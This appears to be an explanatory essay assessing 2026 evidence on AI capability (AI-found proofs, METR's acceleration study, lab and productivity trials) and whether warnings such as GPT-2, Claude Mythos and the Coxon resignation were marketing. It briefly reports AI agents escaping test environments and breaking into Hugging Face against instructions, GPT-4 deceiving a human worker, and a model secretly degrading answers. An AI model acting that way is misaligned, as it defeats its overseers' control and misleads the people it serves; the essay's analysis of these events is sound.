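Measurements of AI from 2026 are very uneven. AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, miscounted coffee mugs in a picture, and had little visible effect on American productivity. The theorems are evidence of AI's capability, but evidence of its power comes mostly from experiments with the people who use it and from economic statistics.

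### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far off the estimate can be. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most roughly 10¹², or about one part in ten billion.

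On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages.

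A computer can confirm that code proves a given statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

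Another way to cheat in Lean is to add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean itself could also be faulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the release that bugs in Lean had once allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs. He bet that the proof would stand anyway, partly because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. Two of the checkers that later accepted the proof address much of his worry, because they have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

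It's harder to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He directed the search, which began in an easier area of mathematics and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof shows what an expert and an AI could do together. A human proof may also follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, although Masullo says it is far from ready.

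### Unique Games and 371 other problems

The results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are better evidence of what AI can do with little human guidance. They covered 372 open problems in mathematics and neighbouring fields. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at about three hours of "thinking" on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium subscription.

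One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the study of which problems computers can solve quickly. The conjecture is about long lists of rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If every rule can hold at once, a computer can easily find a solution. According to the conjecture, if nearly all the rules can hold at once, but not all, finding values that obey even a small fraction of them is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for doing it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

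The conjecture matters mainly for what it implies about other problems. Suppose an engineer wants to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and many other problems have similar limits.

Specialists had been trying hard to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours about OpenAI. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. In text messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she complained that OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without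 help from AI and that its citations were often irrelevant. But she also wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information unlike the ones specialists had used. The proof is accompanied by a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for the whole release. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, 42 percent of the results had complete Lean certificates, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

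They also found that only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a huge number of cases, but proving that something is always true requires an argument.

The proofs vary in originality. One was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, showing that the estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never off by much more than *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10²⁴, that is 10²¹, or about one-eighteenth of the number of primes. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The proof took far more computing power than the average result. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

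### Which critics the proofs count against

Aaronson's title about parrots mocked Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots", as he had to explain to readers who accused him of demeaning the machines. A system that only recombined familiar phrases might write something that looks like a proof, but it would have almost no chance of writing 17 million lines that several independent checkers accept. Someone can still argue that Claude understands nothing about prime numbers, but "souped-up autocomplete" has been a very poor guide to what such a system can do.

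The results are therefore strong evidence against critics who doubted that AI could do such things, as Gary Marcus did in 2025. They are much weaker evidence against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main argument, that AI's effects on society will arrive slowly, because a theorem about primes doesn't change how a hospital or a court works.

Some doubters have changed their minds. The mathematician Masoud Kamgarpour told ABC News Australia in October 2026 that he used to think AI was all hype. His account is more credible than the enthusiasm of people who sell AI, because he can judge the mathematics and started out unimpressed.

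Other mathematicians accept that AI is powerful and object to who controls it. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics complains that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof. It accuses AI companies of using such milestones as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build". But it also calls programs that investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power" and warns that scientific power enables other kinds of power that can threaten human lives. The association makes a version of the self-interest claim but doesn't claim that AI is overestimated, because it thinks the companies are publicizing something real.

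### Whether the proofs are a warning sign

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), written after OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, Aaronson recalls sceptical computer scientists saying twenty years ago that there would be plenty of warning before an AI takeover. The time to panic, they said, would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium Prize problems. AI has since solved such problems, and AI agents have acted outside their permitted bounds in testing. Aaronson accuses colleagues of denying that they ever doubted any of this and of naming some new feat that would really change their minds.

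That is a fair complaint about anyone who named those signs and now ignores them. But people probably chose famous mathematical problems as a sign because they assumed that a machine able to solve them could do nearly everything else. If that assumption is false, AI has solved such problems without gaining the broad ability that solving them was supposed to signal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reason to worry relies on a weaker form of the assumption. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, so the uranium isn't immediately deadly, but the same production line might reach that level. Yudkowsky adds that AI's earlier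 successes could have been on problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance.

Williams takes the possibility seriously but thinks it could be totally wrong. The ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

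The disagreement is partly about how many dangerous abilities a computer can score quickly during training. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs or an attack on a server succeeds, but not whether a drug is safe or a plan to deceive a government would work. The proofs show that AI can now surpass the best people in at least one subject with excellent tests. They make superintelligence look closer mainly to the extent that AI research also has such tests.

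### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR tried to measure how much AI is helping at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

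The main measurement used an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

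METR's overall estimate of a doubled pace rests on this and other evidence, and covers only well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, and if the true figure is 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR had no decisive evidence for this share. More computing power or more staff can also speed up progress, and a fast-growing company usually adds both.

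Outsiders can't check the most important part of the work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. In a separate review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

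METR's measurement bears more directly than any other from 2026 on whether superintelligence is near. It counts against the view that recursive self-improvement is only a rhetorical device, because AI already seems to be helping produce better AI. But doubling the pace is very different from an explosion. At twice the old rate, ten years' worth of the old progress takes five years. In an explosion, each improvement would raise the speed again, so each further ten years' worth would take less time than the one before. METR measured one change of pace, and nobody can tell from that whether another will follow.

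### Easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

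The questions come in families of four closely related versions, so that a model can't pass by getting lucky once. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. For the least consistent model, the share of families it always got right was 80 percentage points lower than the share it got right at least once.

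Most of the drop for the best models can be expected from simple multiplication. If a model answers each question correctly 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). People who make occasional slips would also score worse if they had to get all four right. Kelly and colleagues chose questions similar to ones that models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

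Visual errors accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Someone who sees a model miscount mugs could easily conclude that it is stupid, when it might be reasoning well about a picture it has misread.

The exam also helps explain how the same kind of system can prove famous theorems. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, but the failures used up little besides computing time, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof. A model that runs a warehouse or books flights often has no such checker. If it gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't detect its own mistakes, it will finish a twenty-step job without an error only about 54 percent of the time.

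These results make "godlike" a silly word for today's models. But they are weak evidence about how far off superintelligence is, because the best models already get nearly all of these questions right on a single try. They also don't rule out serious harm, since a criminal who uses AI to look for security holes needs only one of many attempts to work.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Safety advocates often worry that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. Language models do well on written biology tests, and outperform experts on some, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on written tests also help novices do laboratory work.

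Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

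Success meant completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

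There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further in nearly every task. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

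The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that AI models with high test scores in 2025 did not give beginners much practical ability. Critics of the warnings can fairly cite it against anyone who treated those scores as proof that an amateur with a chatbot could already make a virus. But the models were well over a year old by the end of 2026, and the trial didn't examine how much AI helps trained biologists. It also has no bearing on superintelligence, which wouldn't need to rely on a beginner.

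### Programmers who were slower with AI

Sceptics also often cite a METR trial from early 2025, which Joel Becker and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on large software projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

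METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some refused to take part, so the trial missed much of the work in which AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

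The slowdown was measured with early tools, so it would be misleading to cite it as a description of AI in late 2026. But the programmers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so engineers at an AI company could also sincerely believe that AI makes them much faster than it does. METR therefore had good reason to rely on test scores as well as interviews at Anthropic.

### The economy

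If AI were already transforming work across the economy, workers should be producing noticeably more per hour. The economist Jason Furman looked for such effects in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. The gain was small for such a large building boom because companies spent most of the money on imports, which add to other countries' output. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6 percent.

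Neither figure measures whether AI is useful. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never do anything useful. Productivity is a better test, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations take a long time to change how they work. It also counts against executives' promises that AI would quickly transform ordinary businesses. It is much weaker evidence against the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the decisive changes happen inside a single AI company while most offices carry on as before. Productivity statistics would probably not show such a change until it was well under way.

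## Four warnings that were called marketing, and what followed

Jones writes that criti-hype has a long and dull history, in which technologists keep announcing terrible dangers that never arrive. Since 2019, critics have dismissed at least four prominent warnings as marketing, and enough time has passed to check how some of them turned out.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of fairly coherent text, and said it would not release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automatically produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a version about 8 percent of the size instead. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write that post, later co-founded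 Anthropic, which restricted one of its own models seven years after GPT-2.

The researchers made more modest claims than people remember, and they did not mention extinction. They called the decision an experiment, said they weren't sure it was right, and expected that others could copy the work. They admitted that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and that it wrote something reasonable only about half the time, even on familiar subjects like Brexit.

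The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* recounts how journalists wrote that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release" and Reddit users made jokes. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, collected reactions from language researchers in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Most were negative, and some accused OpenAI of seeking media attention. The EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

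OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to find out what was true.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions. By August it had published one half the size of the full model, and it knew of five other groups that had built complete copies, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Vanya Cohen, who helped recreate GPT-2, complained that withholding it mostly slowed people working on defences, because a model like GPT-2 was the best tool for recognising its own fakes (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

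OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it couldn't know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. In a survey by Cornell, another partner, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version. OpenAI considered the increase small enough to make release more acceptable.

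The critics were largely right about GPT-2. It was a poor tool for deceiving people at scale, and withholding it achieved little once others could build it. But the danger OpenAI described was real. In May 2024 the company said it had shut down accounts belonging to five covert influence operations that were using its much better models to write posts and comments, although none had gained much of an audience that way.

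It is harder to say whether the decision was a publicity stunt. It brought OpenAI a lot of attention, which is consistent with a motive of either publicity or caution. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned the fanfare but applauded the attempt at a careful release process. His own institute had also released its text generator, Grover, in stages. So at least some researchers who didn't benefit from OpenAI's publicity thought the precaution was sensible.

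### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Elon Musk had helped fund, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it, including Musk and Gary Marcus. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* quotes the letter's question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signatories wanted to stop the race to ever larger models while other AI research continued, but the magazine describes the letter as a call for an immediate halt to AI development.

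The letter's first footnote cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, a 2021 warning about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Their paper had not claimed that AI was becoming as intelligent as people. They were concerned about harms from companies that exploit workers, take data without permission, flood the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrate power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and tell people when content was machine-made.

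This reply was mainly about priorities, though it is often remembered as a charge of marketing. New Lines Magazine came closer to that charge. It pointed out that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive then awaiting trial for fraud, were among the most prominent people warning of an AI apocalypse. It said such warnings kept their names in the press and made them look like futurist gurus, but added that both men might believe what they said.

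At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short so that people who disagreed about many other things could sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Marcus refused to sign this warning. In an AFP interview that CGTN published as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology. The founders usually answer that someone less careful would build it otherwise. That reasoning lets them continue whether or not they believe in the risk, so outsiders can't infer much about their sincerity from their continued work.

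The pause didn't happen. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month the letter appeared, and announced it in July. Within about a year, Google and Anthropic had released models to rival GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have done his company little harm anyway.

Governments did act, though mildly. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped draft. The bill would have required safety testing and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

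Britain held an international summit in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Critics saw the institute as a product of the same exaggerated fears. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender's podcast with Alex Hanna, the researcher Gina Neff said that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had helped start it, "throwing loads of resources" at existential risk. Three years later it was one of the few bodies that could independently check a company's alarming claim.

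The European Union's AI Act, which legislators agreed on in December 2023, gave each side part of what it had asked for. It requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and to mark synthetic content, as Bender and her colleagues wanted, and it requires safety testing of the most powerful general models. Officials had been drafting the law since 2021, so little of this can be credited to either statement.

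Nobody yet knows whether the signatories were right about extinction or loss of control. Their view that AI would soon compete with people at many kinds of mental work has held up better than the doubts about it. New Lines Magazine wrote that a program able to write code consistently from plain English would be transformative, but that it was hard to imagine one replacing human developers any time soon. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, under the direction of its engineers.

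### Claude Mythos, 2026

In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic had built a more powerful model than any it had sold. The company announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available because it was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave selected organisations access so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

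The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article that described the Mythos announcement as one of many cases of executives calling their own products dangerous. It argued that such talk helps companies avoid regulation and gives large companies more control over the technology's future. The reasoning is that if only the company understands the danger, officials will leave the company to manage it.

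An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026), published three days after the announcement, questioned the frightening stories that AI companies include in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and failures. In one well-known story, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a website's "prove you are not a robot" puzzle by pretending to have poor eyesight. OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and human help that led to this. The essay suggested that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

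The complaint about the GPT-4 story is a good one, because readers can't judge what a model did by itself without knowing what people did for it. Anthropic's claims about Mythos were also hard to judge. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* noted that restricting access to the model kept most security experts from checking them. When a company says its product is too dangerous to show anyone, outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

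The British AI Security Institute did have access. It had been giving AI models hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the institute's job was to measure the model's ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, from first look to complete takeover. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

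The institute called this a step up, but listed several reasons for caution. The testers had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected systems without human help, and that nobody could yet tell how it would do against good defences.

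People who already had opinions about Mythos found support for them in these results. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the security risks credible from the start, wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the institute had backed up Anthropic. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, thought the case for the "much-hyped" model was still undecided because of the doubt about well-defended systems. Both readings were fair, since Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking had passed an independent test, but the larger claim that releasing it would endanger well-run organisations hadn't been tested.

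A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the company attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and the industrial one in three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 free software projects, many of which other software depends on, and flagged 23,019 weaknesses, rating 6,202 as serious. These are the model's own estimates, so the totals don't show how many of the weaknesses are real. But the software's maintainers can check each one, so this claim is much easier to refute than a forecast.

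Other evidence came from an accident. Phillips recounts that in the summer a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, despite instructions not to go online. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had reached outside networks during tests. The British simulations had left it uncertain whether an advanced AI could get into a working company's systems. The Hugging Face break-in showed that one could, though it didn't involve Mythos.

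Anthropic widened access sooner than the April announcement might have suggested. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version of the same class of model, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's next best model. Someone who thought the April restriction was an advertisement could easily see the June release as the product it advertised.

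But the public version was different from the one Anthropic had held back. Filters intercepted risky requests about hacking or biology and usually passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic said at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered the filters. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer filters for those it had vetted more closely. This is roughly what the company had promised in April, when it said it wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards.

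One of those safeguards damaged Anthropic's credibility. Anthropic had made Fable 5 give worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, called this "shockingly hostile". Within days, Anthropic said it would notify users whenever it limited an answer, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Researchers had reason to suspect that a limit described as a safety measure might also hold back competitors. That suspicion concerns how Anthropic used its control over the model, which is a separate question from the model's hacking ability.

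### Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views five days later.

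Coxon's claims were narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon also said that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later.

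Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paddo reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

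The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Axios found neither explanation convincing, because prominent people in AI had been giving similar estimates for years. Hinton had said 10 to 20 percent, and in 2025 Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. People who had held these views long before the sale didn't need it as a reason to express them, though it could still have affected when and how forcefully they spoke.

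Coxon's finances make it unlikely that he was promoting Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He did keep shares in OpenAI, so he had some interest in the industry's value, but going on television to ask governments to slow the industry down would be a poor way to raise that value.

Suspicion came from the right as well as the left. The Daily Wire (2026) questioned how a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television channel overnight as an expert. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called AI extinction a story the industry had imposed on the public. Jones complained that Coxon had given no evidence and little detail about how the catastrophe would happen, and that journalists had repeated round numbers without asking where they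 came from. But Jones called the risk of AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure serious.

Marcus defended Coxon against what he considered character assassination, including false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He thought Coxon was a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, but that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on war or on how people would respond if machines attacked them. Marcus had still seen no convincing account, from Coxon or anyone else, of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, and he found even Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt weak.

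Marcus's title rejected extinction "by 2030", which was not quite what Hubinger had predicted. If Hubinger's 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent. Coxon had said that people in the companies thought extinction could happen by then, but gave no probability. Marcus's objection about the missing explanation applies equally to 2036, but someone could agree with him about 2030 and still find Hubinger's estimate reasonable.

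In October, Marcus predicted that AI would cost lives and said that the White House was wrong to let companies police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Newport, who also doubts that superintelligence is near, still thought it was dangerous to build agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He compared it to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building these agents with almost no loss of expected revenue, because customers mostly want other things.

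Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger. Coxon did give a general answer in a television interview, transcribed in Grabien's *There's a Chance We Could All Die from A.I*. He said that his former colleagues were sincere when they begged for regulation, and that they would love an international body that let everyone move at a reasonable pace.

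### Whether a false alarm discredits the next one

Each of the four warnings combined something people could check with a prediction they couldn't.

| Warning | Claim that people could check | Result | Claim about the future | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | The model writes convincing text | Largely true, but unreliable | People will misuse it at scale | No strong evidence in nine months; some misuse of later models |
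| The 2023 statements | AI is starting to compete with people at general tasks | True for many mental tasks, false for others | People could lose control of AI, or die out | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos | It is much better at hacking than earlier models | True in independent tests | Wide release without safeguards would do serious damage | Unknown, because Anthropic kept safeguards |
| Coxon and Hubinger | People who build AI believe it could kill everyone | Several colleagues confirmed it | The chance is over 10 percent within a decade | Unknown |

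The claims about present ability mostly held up, which doesn't fit the idea that these warnings were only advertising. But advertising can also be true. If Mythos was very good at hacking, Anthropic could both warn people and attract customers by saying so.

Some of the unknowns in the last column are harder to resolve than others, because precautions can hide whether a warning was right. If Glasswing's partners repair their software and the expected attacks never come, sceptics will say that the danger was invented, and Anthropic will say that the programme worked. People still disagree about whether Y2K, the fault that made some computers misread the year 2000, was a false alarm or a success for the repair work. Phillips counts it as a false alarm. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI ended the precaution by releasing the whole model, which did little visible harm.

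Phillips and Jones both cite the story of the boy who cried wolf. Jones worries that constant alarms leave the public unable to tell which ones matter. Phillips points out that the story has a real wolf in it, and that the villagers' mistake was to stop looking.

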